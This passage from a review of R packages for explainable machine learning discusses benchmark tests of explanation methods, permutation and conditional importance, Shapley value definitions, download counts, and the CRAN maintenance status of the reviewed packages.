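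The paper announces a quantitative evaluation but gives no scores, so it offers no evidence about which method is better. Afful acknowledges that the framework handles only tabular data, can be very slow on large datasets, and does not test whether people find the explanations helpful.

### Tests with known answers

Metrics such as infidelity are indirect because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary black-box model. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, so they knew exactly how each one used its inputs. They compare these networks to software unit tests, which each check one small piece of behaviour.

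One network simply computes a weighted sum. In another, some variables cancel the effect of others. In a third, the weight of one variable depends on the value of another, as when salary counts differently towards a credit score for young and old applicants. The researchers generated artificial data for each network, applied several explanation methods to 1,000 cases, and repeated the experiment five times. These are the average squared errors for four of the methods, where lower is better:

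| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling variables | Interacting variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |

All four handle the simple case, but none is best at everything. The methods in the last two rows, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, estimate the same quantity in different ways. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its use of a linear model. However, that linear model recovers exact Shapley values with enough samples, so part of the gap between the two methods is probably due to rough approximation, as in the comparison of iml with DALEX.

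The tests also exposed a fault in widely used software that a timing benchmark would not have found. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, should give no credit to variables that have no effect on the prediction, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. The researchers traced the problem to a step that Captum applied at the wrong point, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it.

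The correct answers in these tests depend partly on a convention. Lee and colleagues derived them by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero, and measuring the effect. When two variables act together, the credit can reasonably be divided between them in more than one way, so a method may score badly because it follows another convention. Lee and colleagues also caution that results on handmade networks may not hold for real ones. Since they tested Captum's implementations in Python, their scores don't directly apply to the R versions of LIME or Shapley values.

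Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) checked *xplainfi*, their new R package for variable importance, against existing implementations. The scores were consistent across several simulated datasets and model types, and the running times were competitive. So separate implementations of one method can agree when researchers match them carefully.

One of their examples uses simulated data in which the outcome depends on the variables $x_1$ and $x_3$:

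$$y = 2x_1 + x_3 + \text{noise} .$$

Another variable, $x_2$, has no effect on the outcome but is strongly correlated with $x_1$. Permutation importance for a random forest gave $x_2$ a score of 0.152, compared with 6.67 for $x_1$. Burk and colleagues then used conditional importance, which replaces the values of $x_2$ with new ones that are plausible given the other variables. The score for $x_2$ was then 0.0036, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

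The score of 0.152 is faithful to the model. The forest's predictions got worse when $x_2$ was shuffled, so the forest was using $x_2$ as a partial stand-in for $x_1$. Permutation importance detects this reliance, which may be what an analyst needs to debug the forest. Learning about the process behind the data requires conditional importance, which measures whether $x_2$ adds any information that the other variables lack.

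## The review's conclusions and what has happened to the packages since

Maksymiuk and colleagues describe three trends. R packages had moved from explaining models as a whole towards explaining single predictions, mainly with Shapley values. Fairness was emerging as a subject with its own packages. Some new tools were meant for non-modellers who receive a finished model and want to explore it.

The review concludes that, with such a diverse range of packages, "everyone should be able to find a method convenient to use", and it does not list any gaps. The authors did not test this conclusion on users, and their tables show that for some tasks users had only one package to choose from.

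### From whole models to single predictions

The evidence for the first trend is the packages' release dates. Two packages for global profiles, pdp and ALEPlot, came out in September 2016 and November 2017, and vip, which measures global importance, followed in June 2018. The Shapley packages shapper and fastshap came out in March and November 2019. Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek also point to three even newer packages, shapr, SHAPforxgboost and treeshap.

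These are selected examples, with at least one exception: ExplainPrediction, which divides single predictions among variables, dates from September 2015 and is older than all of them. Across the review's tables, two of the ten packages first released before 2018 have a tick for Predict Parts, compared with ten of the 14 entries from 2018 and 2019.

The shift is real within this sample, but much of it comes from one group, since Biecek co-wrote seven of those ten packages. Without his packages, the share still rises, from two of nine to three of five, but these numbers are too small to rely on.

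Shapley values have become a prominent way to explain models. In *Machine Learning & Statistical Learning*, CRAN's guide to packages in this area, Hothorn, Frick and Kook (2026) call SHAP one of the most frequently used techniques for interpreting models. In their paragraph on explainable AI, they list nine packages dedicated to explanation, five of which deal only with Shapley values.

Older methods have kept their users, though. R Observatory's *Machine Learning & Statistical Learning*, a page on a website that tracks R packages, gives downloads over 30 days in autumn 2026:

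| Package | Main use | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| kernelshap | Shapley values | 6,895 |
| DALEX | Several methods | 6,623 |
| pdp | Partial dependence | 6,515 |
| shapviz | Plots of Shapley values | 6,159 |
| iml | Several methods | 5,665 |
| lime | LIME | 2,979 |
| ICEbox | ICE curves | 2,176 |
| shapr | Shapley values for correlated variables | 1,517 |
| shapper | Access to Python's shap | 419 |

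Ten years after its release, pdp is downloaded almost as often as kernelshap. Some of kernelshap's downloads are automatic, because DALEX now uses it and R installs it along with DALEX.

However, the table misses people who compute Shapley values without any of these packages. Hothorn and colleagues note that xgboost, lightgbm and h2o, which train tree-based models, have the fast algorithm for trees built in. xgboost had 66,120 downloads in the same period, but this figure doesn't show how many users wanted explanations. Shapley values seem to have joined the older methods without replacing them.

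### Fairness and tools for end users

Only one of the 27 packages is dedicated to fairness. The package, also called fairness, offers nine metrics for detecting bias and first appeared in September 2019. Maksymiuk and colleagues infer growing interest in the subject from that recent date and from three newer packages, fairmodels, fairml and aif360. They may have been right, but four packages in a short time are weak evidence of a trend.

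One of the newcomers, fairmodels, checks whether a model behaves similarly for different groups of people. It was still on CRAN in July 2026, when the repository's page for *DALEX* listed it among the packages that use *DALEX*. Hothorn and colleagues don't mention fairness in their guide, so the guide doesn't treat such checks as a standard part of explaining a model.

Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek illustrate the third trend by contrasting flashlight, which helps developers improve a model, with modelStudio and modelDown, which help people explore a model someone else built. A modeller runs a few lines of code and passes on the resulting web page, so the recipient doesn't need R. With arenar, the recipient can explore several models at once in a browser application.

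According to the review, analysis with modelStudio and arenar requires no expert knowledge. This is true of producing the charts but less true of reading them. A hospital manager who opens a modelStudio report still has to know that a partial dependence profile describes the model and not the effect of a treatment. The review shows only that these tools exist, and it would take a study of non-modellers to show that the tools help them.

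### The gaps in 2020 and what filled them

The review's text and tables show several gaps in what the packages could do. Among the entries, only DALEX could diagnose a single prediction, only flashlight could give cases different weights, and survxai was the only model-agnostic tool the authors knew of for survival models. Only one package covered fairness. For correlated variables, the review recommends accumulated local effects and mentions triplot, a package outside the 27 that groups correlated variables and explains each group as if it were one variable.

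The review has two gaps that it doesn't discuss. It doesn't cover counterfactual explanations, which show, for example, what would have to be different for a model to approve a rejected applicant's loan. It also mentions explanations of text and images only when describing Python libraries, and its R examples all use the tabular *Titanic* data.

The survex package has replaced survxai for explaining survival models. A survival model predicts the chance of surviving past each point in time, so a variable can matter a lot in the first month and hardly at all after a year. A single importance score would hide this, but survex can show how a variable's importance changes over time.

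For correlated variables, shapr changes the definition of the Shapley value itself. The calculation requires $v(S)$, the average prediction with the variables in $S$ fixed. The usual version fills in the remaining variables from the whole dataset, even if the combination is implausible. The conditional version, which shapr provides, uses only values that are plausible given those already fixed. If $x_S$ stands for the fixed values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining variables, the two versions are

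$$v_{\text{usual}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big] .$$

The choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone, but the data also includes tax paid, and income fully determines tax. The average score is 50 and one applicant scores 70.

| | Average score after fixing tax alone | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of tax |
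|---|---|---|---|
| Usual version | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Conditional version | 70 | 10 | 10 |

In the usual version, fixing the value of tax has no effect because the model doesn't use it. In the conditional version, knowing the tax reveals the income, so tax gets half of the credit, which would mislead an analyst who is debugging the model. But the usual version has to evaluate the model on people whose tax doesn't match their income, and a more complicated model's predictions for such people may be meaningless. The conditional version in shapr avoids this problem but introduces the other, so the analyst has to decide which question to ask.

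R gained a package for counterfactual explanations in 2023, when Susanne Dandl and colleagues released counterfactuals. Tools for explaining text and image models are still more common in Python, and most of the recent libraries for explaining language models are also in Python.

Some modelling software now also includes tools for interpreting models. Besides the tree packages with built-in Shapley values, Hothorn and colleagues' guide has listed funcml since June 2026. This framework trains, tunes and interprets models through one interface. Packages like this avoid the compatibility problems that the review examined, but only for models trained inside the framework. They don't help an analyst compare those models with one from scikit-learn.

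The guide's paragraph on explainable AI mentions neither diagnostics for single predictions nor case weights, so these two gaps may have attracted less attention.

### Does a place on CRAN show that a package is maintained?

Maksymiuk and colleagues believed their criteria had selected mature packages with everyday users. They added that a place on CRAN is proof that a package works, that someone has tested it and that someone still maintains it.

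The review's own table gives reason to doubt the last of these claims. The latest update it lists for mcr is from February 2014, seven years before the third version of the review. Five other packages (ALEPlot, ExplainPrediction, fscaret, ICEbox and pdp) had gone more than two years without a release.

CRAN keeps checking packages as R changes. If a check finds a serious problem, CRAN gives the maintainer a deadline and may remove the package if the problem isn't fixed in time. A CRAN listing is therefore some evidence that a package still passes these checks, but a package that keeps passing can stay for years without anyone working on it.

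For example, *shapper*, by Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), has not changed since 28 August 2020, though CRAN (2026) was still checking it on 26 November 2026. A finished package may not need updates. The lack of them is more of a concern for *shapper* because it depends on a Python library that other people develop, and changes to that library can stop it working properly.

CRAN can also archive popular packages. It archived fastshap in May 2026, along with itsdm, which depended on fastshap and modelled where species live. R Observatory (2026) counted 270 packages archived that month.

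Removal from CRAN is often temporary. The review singled out treeshap as a potentially important tool before it was on CRAN. CRAN later accepted the package, then archived it on 17 December 2025 because nobody had corrected its problems in time, according to a CRAN check record (2026). Michael Mayer, who wrote flashlight, resubmitted it in April 2026. The new version was published on 24 April, according to CRAN's *treeshap* (2026), and it passes all 13 checks, according to R Observatory's *treeshap*.

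According to R Observatory's *Archived packages*, CRAN has archived packages 14,648 times and restored them 6,483 times, or about 44 returns for every 100 removals. Currently, 8,699 packages are not on the live listing. An analyst who finds a package missing may be able to wait for its return, install an old version, or take over the repairs, as Mayer did.

The outcome for modelDown is less clear. Its latest version dates from April 2020, when it returned to CRAN 12 days after being removed for errors in its example code. R Observatory's *modelDown* page lists about 3,200 downloads in a year. It also has a warning that CRAN would archive the package unless someone fixed its problems before 31 July 2026, and the CRAN page for *modelDown* (Biecek, Tatarynowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives the same deadline.

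There are signs that CRAN has since removed modelDown, but neither is conclusive. CRAN archived at least 48 packages on 12 October 2026 for problems that remained uncorrected despite reminders. Also, modelDown was once the only package that used *drifter* (Biecek, 2019), another of the group's packages, but R Observatory now lists no packages that depend on *drifter*.

The DALEX page and the machine-learning guide together give this tally of the 27 packages for the second half of 2026:

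| Status | Number | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| On CRAN | 14 | auditor, DALEX, DALEXtra, EIX, iBreakDown, ICEbox, iml, ingredients, lime, live, modelStudio, pdp, shapper, vivo |
| Past its deadline, outcome unclear | 1 | modelDown |
| Archived | 1 | fastshap |
| In neither list | 11 | ALEPlot, ExplainPrediction, fairness, flashlight, forestmodel, fscaret, mcr, randomForestExplainer, smbinning, survxai, vip |

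The 11 packages in the last row may still be on CRAN, because the DALEX page lists only packages that use DALEX and the guide is selective. CRAN's guides together cover about 22% of its active packages, according to *CRAN growth*, a news report on the repository. The tally is also a poor basis for comparing research groups. Ten of the 14 packages known to survive are Biecek's, but the DALEX page makes his packages easier to find than anyone else's.

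Packages on the list also differ widely in how active they are. DALEX had a new release on 15 July 2026, while *auditor*, by Gosiewska, Biecek and colleagues (2023), was last released in October 2023.

DALEX matters most, because 18 other packages on CRAN cannot run without it. One of them is tidysdm, which models the distribution of species, so DALEX is also used outside the group that wrote it. Sharing a package saves work, but if the maintainers of DALEX missed a deadline and CRAN archived it, all 18 could be at risk, as itsdm was when CRAN archived fastshap. DALEX itself now relies on kernelshap, which exposes it to the same kind of risk.

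### Explanations that question a model

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), Biecek and Wojciech Samek argue that incompatible goals are slowing research on explainable AI. They divide the field into two cultures. "BLUE XAI" serves human values and concerns such as trust, ethics and legal requirements. "RED XAI" serves people who study and test models, for instance to extract knowledge from a model that works well or to find and fix bugs in a faulty one. Biecek and Samek consider RED XAI under-explored and important for the safety of AI systems.

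The 2020 review lists the goals of RED XAI, such as debugging and learning about the data, alongside goals that belong mostly to BLUE XAI, such as winning users' trust and complying with the law. The review's six tasks don't separate the two sets of goals, and the same chart can serve either. Suppose a Shapley chart shows that an applicant's postcode contributed most to a rejection. A bank could send the chart to the applicant as a justification. An analyst could instead ask why the postcode matters so much, look for similar cases and train another model without it.

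This argument is a reason for caution about the tools for end users that the review favours. A polished report may persuade people to accept a model that deserves more scrutiny, especially if they can't tell whether the explanation is faithful. But end users can question models too. A doctor reading a modelStudio report might notice an implausible relationship that the modeller missed.

It also changes which gaps look most serious. Nine of the review's entries both divide a prediction among the variables and measure the variables' importance over the dataset, but only DALEX compares the model's errors on similar cases to show whether a particular prediction can be trusted. That comparison may be more useful to someone challenging a decision than another way of dividing up the prediction.
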